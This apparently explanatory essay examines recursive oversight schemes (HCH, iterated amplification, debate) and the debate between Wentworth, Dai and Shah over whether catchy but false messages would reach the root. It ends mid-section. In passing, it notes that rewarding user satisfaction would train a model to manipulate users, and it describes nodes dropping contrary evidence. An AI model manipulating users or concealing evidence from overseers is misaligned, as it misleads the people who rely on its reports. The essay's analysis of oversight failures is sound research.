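# Memetic selection in recursive human oversight: when ideas that spread crowd out ideas that are true

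## Recursive oversight and the worry about ideas that spread

Recursive oversight is a family of proposals for supervising an AI system on questions too large for any one person to check. The overseer is a tree of people, or of models that imitate people. Someone at the top splits the hard question into easier ones and gives those to helpers, who may split them again. The helpers then pass their answers back up, and someone combines them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, developed the idea between about 2016 and 2018. One objection is that the answers reaching the top may be the ones people like to pass on, whether or not they are true, even when everyone in the tree means well.

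Training a model requires someone to supply the right answers or at least judge the model's attempts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where one person can do neither. Waiting to see how the economy turns out takes years, and a quick substitute, such as asking users whether they are satisfied, rewards a model for manipulating its users. The reason to use a tree is that someone who cannot check a whole economic policy may well be able to check one forecast inside it, and if enough people each check a part, perhaps the whole gets checked. This depends on an assumption, which the paper acknowledges, that hard questions can be divided in this way.

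### A tree of copies

An older post, Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, gives the purest version of the idea. He published it in January 2016 and again on the forum LessWrong in 2018. He imagines a man called Hugh who owns a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy of Hugh, and so on. The recursive acronym HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH". HCH is meant to define a good answer, which the researcher Beth Barnes described on the podcast AXRP (2021) as what a person would say given more thought and more resources.

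H is the person (or team) whose copies make up the tree. Each node is one copy of H, its parent is the node that asked it a question, and the root is the top node, whose answer is the output.

In an example from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, with findings invented here, a city must choose between two designs for a public transit system. The root asks three helpers which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what could go wrong with each. The cost helper can't answer directly either, so it asks a second level of helpers about construction, maintenance, and how to weigh money spent now against money spent later. The construction helper looks up comparable projects, adjusts for the differences, and reports that design A costs a fifth more to build. The maintenance helper reports that A is cheaper to run. The cost helper combines the two and tells the root that the costs come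 out about even over thirty years. The root considers this alongside the answers on usefulness and risk, makes the remaining value judgements, such as how much risk of delay to accept for a better service, and picks A.

The root never saw the comparable projects. It saw three short answers, and it either trusted the helpers who gave them or asked other helpers to check. Recursive oversight's saving in labour depends on the root not having to examine the projects itself.

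Readers of Christiano's post asked how the recursion ever stops. If every copy passed the question on unchanged, the tree would grow forever and do no work. The commenter Vaniver answered that each copy should settle whatever it can by itself and split only the rest, and that a stuck copy can report upward that it made no progress. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what a tree could do with ten levels, ten questions per node and one day of thought per question, which comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if nodes could also pass references to one another, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reply was that nobody becomes fluent in calculus in a day.

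### Helpers who can be asked again

In the basic tree, a helper answers once and can't be questioned again, a limit that strong HCH relaxes. Ought, a research group that set out to build such systems from workers with fifteen minutes each, gives the clearest account in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Ought first lets a worker pass along a reference to data, such as a long book, without reading it, and then lets workers hold references to other workers. A node can send its helper a follow-up question. It can also send a third node a reference to the helper, so that the third node can question the helper directly. Each reference picks out the helper at a particular moment in the conversation, so a node can go back to an earlier moment and ask something else. Real people can't return to an earlier state, so a practical version would give the written record to a new worker.

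This helps with the transit question. A parent who doubts the "fifth more" estimate can ask which projects it rests on, or let the root ask. With enough such links, the tree begins to resemble a scientific community more than a chain of command. The links also let a striking claim spread along more paths than the one from helper to parent.

Ought raises the related difficulty that every worker may act sensibly on what they can see while the whole computation goes wrong, because nobody sees all of it. It suggests turning the record of the tree into data that additional workers can inspect, but concedes that inspecting a huge record in small pieces may be hard for the same reasons the original problem was.

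### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Nobody can hire a billion copies of one person. Iterated amplification, the scheme that Christiano and colleagues proposed, tries to approximate the tree by training. It runs as follows:

1. H receives a question and puts subquestions to the current model, X. H then writes an answer using what X returned. The combination of H and several calls to X is the amplified system, Amplify(X).
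2. X trains on these questions and answers until it can predict what the amplified system would say. People often call this step distillation, and the whole scheme iterated distillation and amplification.
3. H starts again, with the improved X as helper.

At first X answers at random, so it learns only what H can answer unaided. H can then split slightly harder questions into ones X can handle, and X learns to answer the harder questions too. If the imitation were perfect, each round would add a level to the tree of subquestions. To save H time, a second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the results.

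If the process converges, the model gives the same answers as H does with the model's help, or X = Amplify(X). HCH is a solution of this equation, but in 2018 cousin_it pointed out that there may be others. One example is a model that responds to every question with a "universal answer", which makes whoever reads it give the same answer. This model satisfies the equation if H always consults it before replying. Christiano agreed that the definition doesn't single out one solution unless every chain of questions ends, and that ruling out a bad solution would take work.

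The experiments in the 2018 paper do not bear on this. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and a hand-written program split the questions in place of a person. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the problem. These results are encouraging about the training loop but, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they are no evidence that people can split real questions. Once trained, X also need not work through the tree and may reach its answers some other way. If the tree tended to pass a certain kind of answer upward, X could learn the same tendency and leave no subanswers for anyone to inspect.

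### Debate

A related proposal replaces the cooperative helpers with opponents. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

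Their example is choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and trusts that a competent opponent would have steered the debate towards any fatal flaw.

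Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Replace the judge with a fast algorithm J, meaning one whose running time is bounded by a power of the length of the question q. On its own, J(q) settles the problems in the class P. If one agent may supply a piece of evidence x for J to check, the reach grows to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With a reply from an opponent, Alice wins if

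∃x ∀y J(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if she has some opening x that survives every possible reply y. Let the number of turns grow with the length of the question, and perfect play solves everything in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory however long it takes. Recursion over an exponentially large tree falls in that class, so long as the tree is not too deep. The authors say plainly that this is only an analogy. J does not get tired or charmed.

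In amplification, an independent copy of the model with no side to defend answers the subquestions, while in debate a debater trying to win answers them. The debater's opponent therefore has a reason to attack bad arguments, but the debater also has a reason to find whatever persuades the judge.

### Where the schemes stand

Iterated amplification in its full form remains mostly an idea, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists it among techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. Parts of it are in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) breaks a task into a tree of small choices that a non-expert can make. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had a model split the tasks and gave human raters the parts it was unsure of. Committees of three raters got 64.5% of questions right with this help and 62.5%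 without. On the questions that the model got wrong when working alone, though, their accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without. The comparison is observational, and on one dataset the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters there were mostly reviewing its answers. Research on debate is more active. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) both study human judges.

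Trees of this shape are now an ordinary software feature. OpenAI's developer documentation describes an "agent tree" in which a root agent starts sub-agents, which can start their own. In one example, the root sends a code change to three agents, one to look for errors, one for security problems and one for missing tests, and then reconciles their findings into a single review. Here too, the root decides what to keep in the final answer. However, these agents do not imitate a trusted person, and their purpose is to get work done faster rather than to oversee an AI.

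### What counts as corrupted output

Here, a meme is an idea, argument or phrase that one mind or model copies from another. Its appeal, or memetic fitness, is how readily recipients pass it on, whether or not it is true. In memetic selection, messages with more appeal become more common as people pass them along. A process is truth-tracking if different facts would have led to a different output. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees does not track the temperature, even on a day when it is 20 degrees.

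The root's output is corrupted when its content is explained by what people pass on rather than by the facts. In the transit question, a node deep in the cost branch might mention a town that went bankrupt over its trams. Because it is a good story, the parent puts it first in its own answer, and it is what the root remembers. The output is corrupted if the story would have reached the root and led to the same answer in a world where trams usually pay for themselves. This holds even if trams do in fact lose money. A false answer is not necessarily corrupted, since a node can follow good evidence to a wrong conclusion.

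Selection by itself does no harm. If nodes mostly pass on what they have checked, true answers have more appeal and selection helps them spread. The disagreement is about how often that holds in a very large tree.

None of this requires anyone to lie. Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of a model, all trained only to solve the problem in front of them, have an advantage over human organisations because there are no office politics or conflicting preferences to manage. That removes one familiar reason why reports get worse on their way up a hierarchy. The tram story can still spread without office politics or conflicting preferences, because each person who repeats it may sincerely find it important.

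A different failure occurs when a question is split badly as it is passed down to helpers. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's proposals which he endorsed as a reasonable account, gives the example of an operator who wants more revenue for YouTube. One group of helpers turns this into a goal of more views, and another group, unaware of the purpose, meets the goal by counting each view three times. The helpers answered the wrong question because it was badly worded, not because a catchy idea had spread.

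Plain noise is easier to deal with. The same FAQ uses the term reliability amplification for combining agents who are right, for example, 80% of the time into a group that is right far more often. On a yes-or-no question, a majority of three such agents is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%, provided they make their mistakes independently. Copies of one person are unlikely to do so when judging a persuasive argument. An argument that convinces one will probably convince the others, and then voting adds nothing. The FAQ treats this case separately as security amplification, which means shrinking the set of inputs that make a group of well-meaning agents "go insane". Its example is a weirdly compelling argument. Memetic corruption is similar, except that a node in the tree can write the argument by accident, without an outsider supplying it.

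The FAQ and cousin_it's question about the universal answer raised parts of this worry early, but they didn't explain why such arguments should be expected to reach the root. An explanation came in a 2022 exchange on the Alignment Forum. The researcher John Wentworth had argued that HCH would inherit the failings of real bureaucracies. Wei Dai doubted this because economists usually trace those failings to people with different interests, and the copies in HCH share theirs. Dai asked for an example, and Wentworth described a message that climbs the tree because each reader finds it worth passing on.

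## The case that selection dominates good intentions

Wentworth's example, from a comment, begins with a node far down the tree. Its parent asked it a small question, such as what a comparable tramline cost per kilometre. The node ignores the question and replies "the top-level question asker urgently needs to know X!", with an argument for X. Wentworth doesn't explain why a node would do this, but his argument only requires it to happen in some nontrivial fraction of cases. Someone working alone on a small question might well do it if they thought they had noticed something important.

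The parent wanted a cost but got a warning. Wentworth leaves out the parent's reasoning, but it is easy to reconstruct. The parent has little time and sees only its own part of the tree, so it can't tell whether the root already knows about X. The root may choose badly if X is true and the parent drops it, whereas forwarding a false X adds only one sentence, and somebody higher up can look into it. A conscientious person will therefore often forward it. The next node up faces the same choice, but also knows that a copy of itself thought the message worth forwarding. The message works like a chain letter because it includes a reason to pass it along.

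In a very large tree this happens many times. The tree that cousin_it described has about 1.1 billion nodes. If one node in a million sends up an urgent warning, the tree produces about 1,100 warnings, but the root reads only ten answers, so most of the warnings never reach it. When several reach the same parent, the parent has room for one and keeps the one that seems to matter most. Wentworth concludes that the root may end up reading "very-highly-optimized memes", the winners from a pool of candidates that grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

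Selection has much the same effect as if someone had written a thousand warnings, tried them all on H, and kept the ones that worked best, even though no node was looking for a persuasive message. Every reader on the way up is a copy of H, so a message that persuades one needs no changes to persuade the next. Enlarging the tree, which is the normal way to handle a harder question, makes the problem worse because more nodes produce more warnings to choose from.

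This argument depends on Wentworth's assumption that a message's appeal is independent of whether it is correct, which his comment does not defend. If H usually kept the warning with better evidence when choosing between warnings, the same competition would bring true warnings to the root.

### Effects of a strategy that nobody adopted

Wentworth's original post links to *Unconscious Economics*, a LessWrong essay, to support the claim that selection works regardless of what people intend. The essay distinguishes three ways a reward can change behaviour. People may pursue the reward deliberately, they may drift towards whatever it reinforces without noticing, or the reward may change only who succeeds, so that the outcome shifts although no individual has changed. Economics courses mostly teach the first, and the essay suggests that the other two probably matter more.

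One of its examples is people who earn money for each view of their videos. Some of them naturally write titles that are slightly closer to clickbait. They get more views and gradually more influence, and the rest find it harder to compete. A video maker with some integrity may be right that they would never write a misleading title and wouldn't know how to write an effective one, but this happens anyway. Even a maker who just posts videos they like, and then does more of what worked, gets pushed in the same direction. The site ends up looking as if its contributors had adopted a strategy of tricking viewers, though none of them had.

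One reader objected that YouTube can adjust its recommendations to punish misleading titles. The reply was that the essay's argument is from first principles and includes no empirical claim about YouTube. That seems fair, but the objection matters for HCH because selection favours whatever the selectors reward. If nodes reward careful answers, those answers will spread.

Only part of the essay's argument applies to the basic tree. The copies earn nothing and remember nothing from one question to the next, so they can't pursue a reward or learn from having had a message forwarded. No copy gains influence over the others either. That leaves selection among messages, and Wentworth writes that in HCH the selection effects "mostly apply to memetics". He adds that where a node can call on the same helper repeatedly, selection also acts on the helpers themselves. A node with several helpers to choose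 from will presumably go back to the ones whose answers it liked.

Wentworth's argument requires only selection among messages. Well-meaning copies are a good defence against deliberate manipulation, but a much weaker one against a process that doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

### Leaving out the evidence against

The urgent warning depends on an unusual node that abandons its task. Later in the exchange, Wentworth suggested a second channel that depends only on a common habit. Dai had pointed out that everyone in human institutions has a reason to claim more credit than they deserve, so those institutions are weak evidence about a tree where nobody has that reason. Wentworth answered that people distort credit partly by reflex, and that copies of people would have the same reflexes, including a tendency to conceal evidence and arguments that contradict their own answers. An answer with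 the contrary evidence removed would then "presumably" travel further up the tree.

Suppose the construction helper in the transit question finds six comparable projects. Five suggest that design A costs a fifth more to build, and the sixth came in cheaper. The helper can think of a reason why the sixth was unusual and leaves that project out. The cost helper receives a figure with no caveat and uses it. If the answer had included the sixth project, the cost helper would have had to hedge or use another question to find out what happened there. The cost helper may then drop a doubt of its own from its answer. By the time the root reads that the costs come out about even, several qualifications may be missing even though nobody has written a false sentence.

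This channel looks more dangerous than the urgent warning. A root worried about chain letters can tell every node to ignore messages that nobody asked for. No such rule catches a missing caveat, because the answer is on topic and looks like what the parent wanted. If the habit is H's, every node has it, not just one in a million.

Each parent is a copy of the person who wrote the answer, so it knows the habit from its own experience and could counter it by asking for the evidence on the other side, or by distrusting any answer that includes none. Wentworth cites no evidence on whether people do this reliably. He extends his argument to nodes that bury tests likely to prove them wrong. He also applies it to blame, since a node that successfully pins an error on another part of the tree will have the more popular account of what went wrong.

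### Companies full of decent people

Most of Wentworth's evidence comes from working life. He called his post an uncharitable rant, meant to convey his intuitions rather than his considered view. When a reader complained that such rants are deliberately one-sided, he agreed but defended the format. Dai and the researcher Rohin Shah both replied that copies in a tree differ from employees in important ways.

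Wentworth calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He argues that having everyone try to help would not set HCH apart from real bureaucracies, because the large majority of real bureaucrats are decent people who are also trying to help, and bureaucracies are still incompetent. When Dai pressed him, he described the startups where he had worked, which had around 20 people each. Almost nobody there seemed to be gaming the credit, but the startups still had plenty of coordination problems.

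Some of Wentworth's cases involve only two people. When a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve works with a lawyer who knows the law, he expects them to produce a worse contract than an owner who was also an expert in contracts, even though people have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to find a fix. He says he has seen the same problem with product designers and engineers. A commenter with an engineering background described design teams of ten in which everyone had to keep explaining things to everyone else, because the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm. The commenter thought the project would collapse if the ten were replaced by a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

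Another commenter had lived in a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to be honest about their exposures, but still spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. Most of the negotiating stopped when they began charging one dollar per microcovid, a unit of infection risk. The commenter argued that a price conveys information that takes even honest people with shared aims a lot of work to convey. Wentworth similarly thinks that working out how much credit each part of an organisation deserves is hard even when nobody cheats.

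Together, these cases are decent evidence that good intentions don't make a group work well, but much weaker evidence of memetic selection. In the contract, the laser and the shared house, one person knows something and can't easily convey it to another. None of them involves a catchy falsehood beating a true answer. Someone could accept every story and conclude that HCH would be clumsy, without expecting its output to be full of highly optimised memes.

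One commenter thought the evidence from companies pointed the other way, because large groups clearly achieve things that individuals can't. Among startups backed by the investor Y Combinator, the commenter said, a company's sale value rises roughly in line with its number of employees. Wentworth replied that success tends to cause hiring, and that Instagram had, as he recalled, 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. He agreed that some problems can be divided well, as on an assembly line, but worried that a plan to align AI by dividing up the problem could fail if even one part can't be divided. This is a reasonable defence of his case against dividing problems up, but it doesn't address the case about memes.

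*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (2025) may be a closer parallel to the tree. It argues that an AI company could accept a significant risk of human extinction in return for revenue even if virtually every employee would prefer the opposite. It suggests that the company might selectively hire people whose beliefs are already biased in a convenient direction. As in unconscious economics, everyone is sincere, and the selection happens in hiring. Another suggested mechanism is a collective action problem, in which no employee can change the outcome alone. Neither mechanism transfers easily to HCH, because it hires nobody after the designers have chosen H, and its copies can be expected to make the same choice in the same situation.

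Wentworth's largest claim is that memetic selection already cripples our civilisation to a "pretty significant extent". He was replying to another participant, who had asked whether he would expect this of any sufficiently large civilisation, and he allowed that it is only one way to frame the problem. He gave no example. The claim is plausible, since false rumours can spread faster than their corrections, but it is hard to use as evidence about HCH. People in a civilisation compete for money and status, and many profit from spreading things that aren't true. The reason for using copies in HCH was to remove those motives.

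### The relay experiment

Wentworth also pointed to an experiment run by Ought, which he knew about partly from a participant. As he recalled, each person had about five minutes to work on a hard programming problem and write notes in a shared document before handing it on. The participant told him that the document was mostly useless. People spent their five minutes catching up, repeated each other's work and made little cumulative progress. Eventually someone, supposedly usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem alone.

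*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, is the official account of the experiment, which ran from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically and whose puzzles require some mathematics and a working program. Each player had ten minutes. The first player saw only the problem, and each later player took over the notes and code. In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them, and solved four.

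The players solved only four of the 40 problems, but many of the problems got little time. The 48 hours of work averaged 72 minutes per problem, and Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes. The time was also spread unevenly. Fifteen of the problems had five players or fewer, and so at most 50 minutes of work, while one problem took up 41 turns. A lone programmer who stopped after 50 minutes would have left some of those fifteen unsolved too. The write-up concludes only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient, since nobody ran a rigorous comparison. In the discussion below it, one of the organisers said there was not much to conclude, because the fault might lie with the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

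Wentworth says his story basically matches the official one, and it does match on the main difficulty. A player who commented on the write-up remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read them. But work did accumulate on some problems. On Prize Strings, players quickly built on earlier players' work and got the right answer. On another problem, the answer was off by only 0.00000001 after 13 separate attempts. The commenter made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the whole problem.

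The relay was also a poor imitation of HCH. People worked in a single line and each saw the whole problem and everything written so far, whereas each node in a tree sees one subquestion. In 2019 Ought built Mosaic, which was closer to HCH. Ought's *Factored Cognition* page describes it as a prototype for splitting questions recursively, with pointers. Goldhaber and Evans accept that the relay results will be less relevant if tree-shaped splitting turns out to be important.

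So the relay is modest evidence that splitting a problem into ten-minute pieces is hard. It is even weaker evidence for memetic selection, and in one respect it is evidence against memetic selection. A meme has to survive being passed on, and if players mostly skimmed the notes, repeated old work or started again, very little was surviving, whether catchy or dull. Wentworth's argument works only if the tree is bad at passing on careful reasoning and good at passing on appealing claims. That is possible, since a slogan is easier to hand over than a derivation, but nothing in the reports of the relay shows it happening.

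The clearest case of something false being copied is the 41-player chain, which made substantial progress on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. Early on, someone wrote a line of code that recorded the first digit of each number incorrectly, and the line was still there when the last player finished. The error passed through many well-meaning people because code stayed in the file unless someone changed it, and finding the bug meant understanding both the problem and the program in ten minutes. Its appeal played no part, and because a relay has only one document, players never had to choose between rival versions of an answer.

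Players began marking their notes with square brackets and strikethroughs to show later players which parts to skip. This is a kind of selection, but nobody recorded whether the notes people kept reading were correct.

*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, a study that came up in connection with the relay, is more suggestive. People used a tool one after another, and each could pass only limited advice to the next. According to the summary in the discussion of Goldhaber and Evans, passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse. The researchers speculated that having a theory led people to stop experimenting too soon. A sincere explanation can therefore reach the next person and still do harm. However, the study did not include the competition between messages that Wentworth's argument depends on. An experimenter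 could test that argument by giving a tree of people several rival answers to each subquestion, some vivid and false, and measuring whether the false ones are more common near the root than at the bottom.

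## The case that a tree of copies is unlike a human institution

Wei Dai objected that Wentworth was applying intuitions about existing institutions to a setting that differs from them in two ways. Real people have different interests and values, even if most of them are consciously trying to help. They are also expensive, so institutions have to economise on them. Neither is true of copies in a tree, and Dai found nothing in Wentworth's post, or in the essays it linked to, that explained why the same problems would still arise. Dai doubted HCH himself, for other reasons, but he thought Wentworth was too confident, or at least hadn't explained his reasoning.

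### Organisations without conflicting interests

The first difference comes from the theory of the firm, the part of economics that studies why companies exist and what limits their size. According to Dai, its models all explain inefficiency by assuming that participants want different things. If they all wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiency in the models would disappear. It would then be hard to explain why people work in large hierarchical firms instead of as independent contractors, or why monopolies do any harm.

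Monopoly is an example. Suppose a seller can make a product for $10, and one buyer values it at $30 and another at $15. At a price of $15, the seller makes two sales and earns $10. At $30, the seller makes one sale and earns $20, so the second buyer goes without, although a sale to that buyer at any price between $10 and $15 would have left both sides better off. The seller can't fix this by asking the buyers what the product is worth to them, because both would understate it. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that copies of a single AI wouldn't have this problem, because they share the same values and so can get honest answers from each other. In the transit question, the construction helper gains nothing by distorting its estimate, and the cost helper knows that.

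Rohin Shah replied to that earlier post that honesty doesn't prevent every loss. At the large companies where he had worked, the company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand, even though his aims didn't conflict with the company's. By the end of the discussion, though, he was more convinced that conflicts of interest cause significantly larger losses than anything else. Dai still had some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that even people with identical values may coordinate poorly. Dai couldn't find where Hanson had described the other causes, and Hanson didn't answer when he asked.

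### What prices tell people who already agree

Wentworth also read about the theory of the firm and came to think that the main difficulty was credit assignment, or working out how much each part of a group contributed to a result. Economists usually treat credit as a way to motivate people, and a group with one goal shouldn't need it for that. Wentworth thinks that credit, like prices, matters at least as much for the information it carries. When steel becomes more expensive, everyone who could use something else has a reason to switch, even if they don't know why the price rose. A group with a single goal could in theory do without prices, but he expects it would still find them efficient.

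The commenter whose housemates charged each other for infection risk supported Wentworth. The housemates had set the charge by putting a value on each person's life, multiplying it by the expected loss of life from catching Covid, dividing by a million and adding up the results. The total was the cost to the house of one extra microcovid. Someone who took a risk paid the charge, and nobody told them off. The same commenter described paying colleagues on the Lightcone team, which runs LessWrong, to stay late for a meeting or move to another desk. Sometimes a request seemed obviously worthwhile until the colleague named a much higher price than expected, which revealed a drawback the commenter hadn't thought of.

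Another participant pointed out that economists of the Austrian school had long described prices as a kind of distributed computation, without assuming different goals. Wentworth agreed that economists talk this way but said he rarely saw it in their mathematics. He said one can calculate the prices implied by any efficient arrangement, but he knew of no proof that a group with one goal will end up using them. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, another LessWrong essay, similarly argues that people need markets and institutions because they can't share their thoughts directly. The copies in HCH can't share their thoughts directly either, because they exchange only messages.

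Dai didn't dispute the examples. He added that conflicting interests make pricing worse, because each side adjusts its figure in its own favor and some mutually beneficial deals fall through. He also asked whether any theory or model showed that credit assignment would be a big problem in HCH. Wentworth gave evidence from startups where he had worked, but no model.

Wentworth seems right that shared goals don't give people each other's knowledge. But the two examples are also fairly encouraging for HCH, because in both, a simple device solved most of the problem once people had thought of it. Like the contract and the laser, neither example involves a persuasive falsehood.

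### Unlimited free labour

Dai continued that it may take a lot of detailed work to find out how much an action burdens someone else, but HCH in theory has an infinite supply of free workers to do it. He asked again why "alignment + infinite free labor" is "still not enough" to overcome the problems of real organisations, a question he thought nobody had answered.

Wentworth had given a partial answer earlier. If extra coordinators were very useful, he would expect companies to keep hiring them until they took up the largest share of the budget. Most companies don't, which suggests that each additional coordinator helps much less than the one before, and that free ones wouldn't change much. But he also gave two reasons to doubt this. Managers do both the coordinating and the hiring, so they may hire too few coordinators to protect their own influence. And really good coordinators are extremely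 expensive, so free ones might matter.

Another commenter proposed spending 90% or even 99% of the tree's work on designing incentives, monitoring and training in careful reasoning, more than any human project could devote to them. Wentworth replied that HCH would have to do that work itself, and that the work seemed about as hard as the alignment problem HCH is supposed to help solve. The same commenter noted that in a trained system it is easier to add labour by widening the tree than by deepening it, which takes more rounds of training.

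For memetic selection, the free labour may matter more than the shared goals. A parent that receives the story about trams bankrupting a town can ask ten new helpers whether trams usually lose money. No company would pay for that many checks on one remark in a report. But more helpers do not give the parent more time to read, so it must still choose which remarks to check and which replies to believe. If it checks only what seems doubtful, a claim that everyone finds obvious gets through no matter how many helpers it has.

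### Shah's disanalogies

Shah agreed with Dai and gave three "disanalogies" between HCH and a bureaucracy. He added a fourth later in the thread.

Shah's first point is about what the workers want. He wrote that typical people in typical bureaucracies don't seem at all aligned with the goals the bureaucracy is meant to pursue. Wentworth asked why imitations of people would be any different. Shah replied that he had in mind an AI system about as competent as a human at some task, not a simulated person with a lifetime of desires. The system would have learned from human demonstrations or preferences and, he hoped, would only be trying to do the task. He conceded that producing such a system might be the "hard part". Even if the copies did have human desires, he thought there would be less politics among them because they would be identical.

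Wentworth then said that he had mostly been thinking of unconscious economics, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Shah's first difference still weakens this argument somewhat. Wentworth's urgent warning starts when a node abandons its question, and a system that only tries to do its task would presumably do that less often than a person would. The difference applies less to the missing caveat, because a model that learns from people's answers may well learn their habit of leaving out contrary evidence.

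The second difference is that every part of the tree is the same model, so someone can work out a sophisticated protocol once and every copy will have it. In a human organisation, the effort of teaching the protocol grows with the number of people. "This one I buy", Wentworth replied. But he said that if HCH needs this to do better than existing institutions, the protocol ought to be central to the proposals, and testing it on people should be a high priority. He credited Ought with doing roughly that and knew of nobody else who was.

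Shah suspected, though not with high confidence, that the players in Ought's relay could have done significantly better with a protocol agreed in advance. His view has some credibility because he had predicted the poor results before anyone played. He expected the relay to take over 50 times as long on one hard problem as he would need alone, which would mean more than 250 hours of work from 1,500 players. He also wrote that it is hard to explain an answer "even between two copies of me", one who knows it and one who doesn't. This is evidence against the idea that copies will understand each other easily just because they are the same person.

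The third difference is size. If each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification and distillation approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰. Shah expected the approximation to be relatively bad, but thought that something so much larger than any human organisation could use different strategies. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He allowed that this might reverse at some enormous size, but said that anything could be defended that way.

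Shah accepted part of this, agreeing that size is a reason for optimism only if a small group at least slightly outperforms an individual, a medium group outperforms a small one, and so on. He believed this condition holds because of his other three differences and because he thought small teams in the real world beat individuals. When he pictured a coalition of copies of himself with time to get used to a protocol, it did much better than one copy, though he found a giant number of copies much harder to picture. Wentworth pictured a group of copies of himself and thought they would basically do fine, mainly because they wouldn't end up using very many copies.

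Size is the weakest of the four as an answer to memetic selection, since a larger tree also produces more messages to select from.

Shah's fourth difference is that outsiders watch large, powerful institutions and force rules on them that small teams can ignore, as when a startup gets away with breaking a law. He presumed that nobody would do this to an alignment scheme. One reply was that safety measures might have a similar effect, for example a requirement that each node keep its work transparent so that people can give feedback on its reasoning. Shah said "maybe". He mostly disagreed that the feedback would be bad in the way outside rules often are, because outsiders give a bureaucracy little attention when they impose rules on it, whereas the designers of an AI system will presumably give theirs a lot. He was unsure whether the transparency requirement would itself be a bad rule that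 causes the usual bureaucratic trouble. Memetic selection can happen in a tree without any outside rules, so being free of them does little to prevent it.

### What shared goals change about catchy messages

Shah conceded that unconscious economics is relevant and "could end up being a major problem" for schemes that divide up questions. But he doubted there is strong real-world evidence that it alone stops teams of agents from being worthwhile.

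That seems correct, but it is a lenient test for an oversight system. A team can be worthwhile because it beats one person on most questions and still be badly wrong on the few where a false answer is appealing. If the root uses the tree to decide whether a powerful AI system is safe, those few questions may be the ones that matter.

Dai's argument is strong when it comes to deception. When everyone has the same goal, a parent who asks whether there is evidence on the other side can expect a sincere reply. But the reply can contain only what the helper noticed and remembered, so shared goals don't by themselves make a message's appeal depend on its truth. Nodes must also be able to tell a good answer from an attractive one, which depends on their skill, their time and the available evidence.

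Better communication wouldn't ensure that true ideas prevail either. *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that companies made of AI copies will spread ideas instantly and with no loss of detail. This would remove much of the difficulty that Shah had in large companies and Wentworth saw in startups, but false ideas would spread just as well. The essay also predicts that every piece of knowledge will get "due consideration", which is the step Wentworth doubts.

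Companies also have the advantage of an outside check. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes planning inside a firm as fast but possibly misguided, and bankruptcy as a slow external check on it. A company whose staff all believe a pleasant but false story about their customers will eventually lose money. HCH as Christiano defined it has no such check, so a tree whose nodes all believed a story like that could go on answering questions forever. Shah made a similar point in the 2019 discussion, observing that merging companies loses the information that comes from seeing which of them fail, though he guessed that the effect was small. Dai replied that each division could still keep its own accounts. A tree has no equivalent of those accounts, because its nodes' answers are judged only by other nodes.

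Anecdotes about companies can't settle how much shared goals help, because in a company motives, costs and communication all vary together. The tree experiment with planted false answers could separate them by comparing two groups, after other people had rated how appealing each answer was. In one group, everyone would earn a bonus if the root got the right answer. In the other, each person would earn a bonus whenever their parent used their answer. If appealing falsehoods became more common on the way up only in the second group, Dai would be right that motives are the main cause of the problem. If they became more common in both, Wentworth's argument would hold even for people who want the same thing. Further groups could add a protocol prepared in advance, or free helpers to check any claim, which would test Shah's second difference and Dai's. Copies of a language model could take people's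 place in much deeper trees, though the result would apply to that model and might not apply to people.

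## The case that a careful design can contain the problem

Joe Collman had already proposed a use for free labour like Dai's when he commented on an earlier post, in which Wentworth set out his research plan and dismissed HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. Collman argued that a tree of copies could spend more than 99% of its time on robustness, meaning work that only prevents or catches the tree's own mistakes. HCH can be that wasteful because it is an ideal that nobody designed to be efficient.

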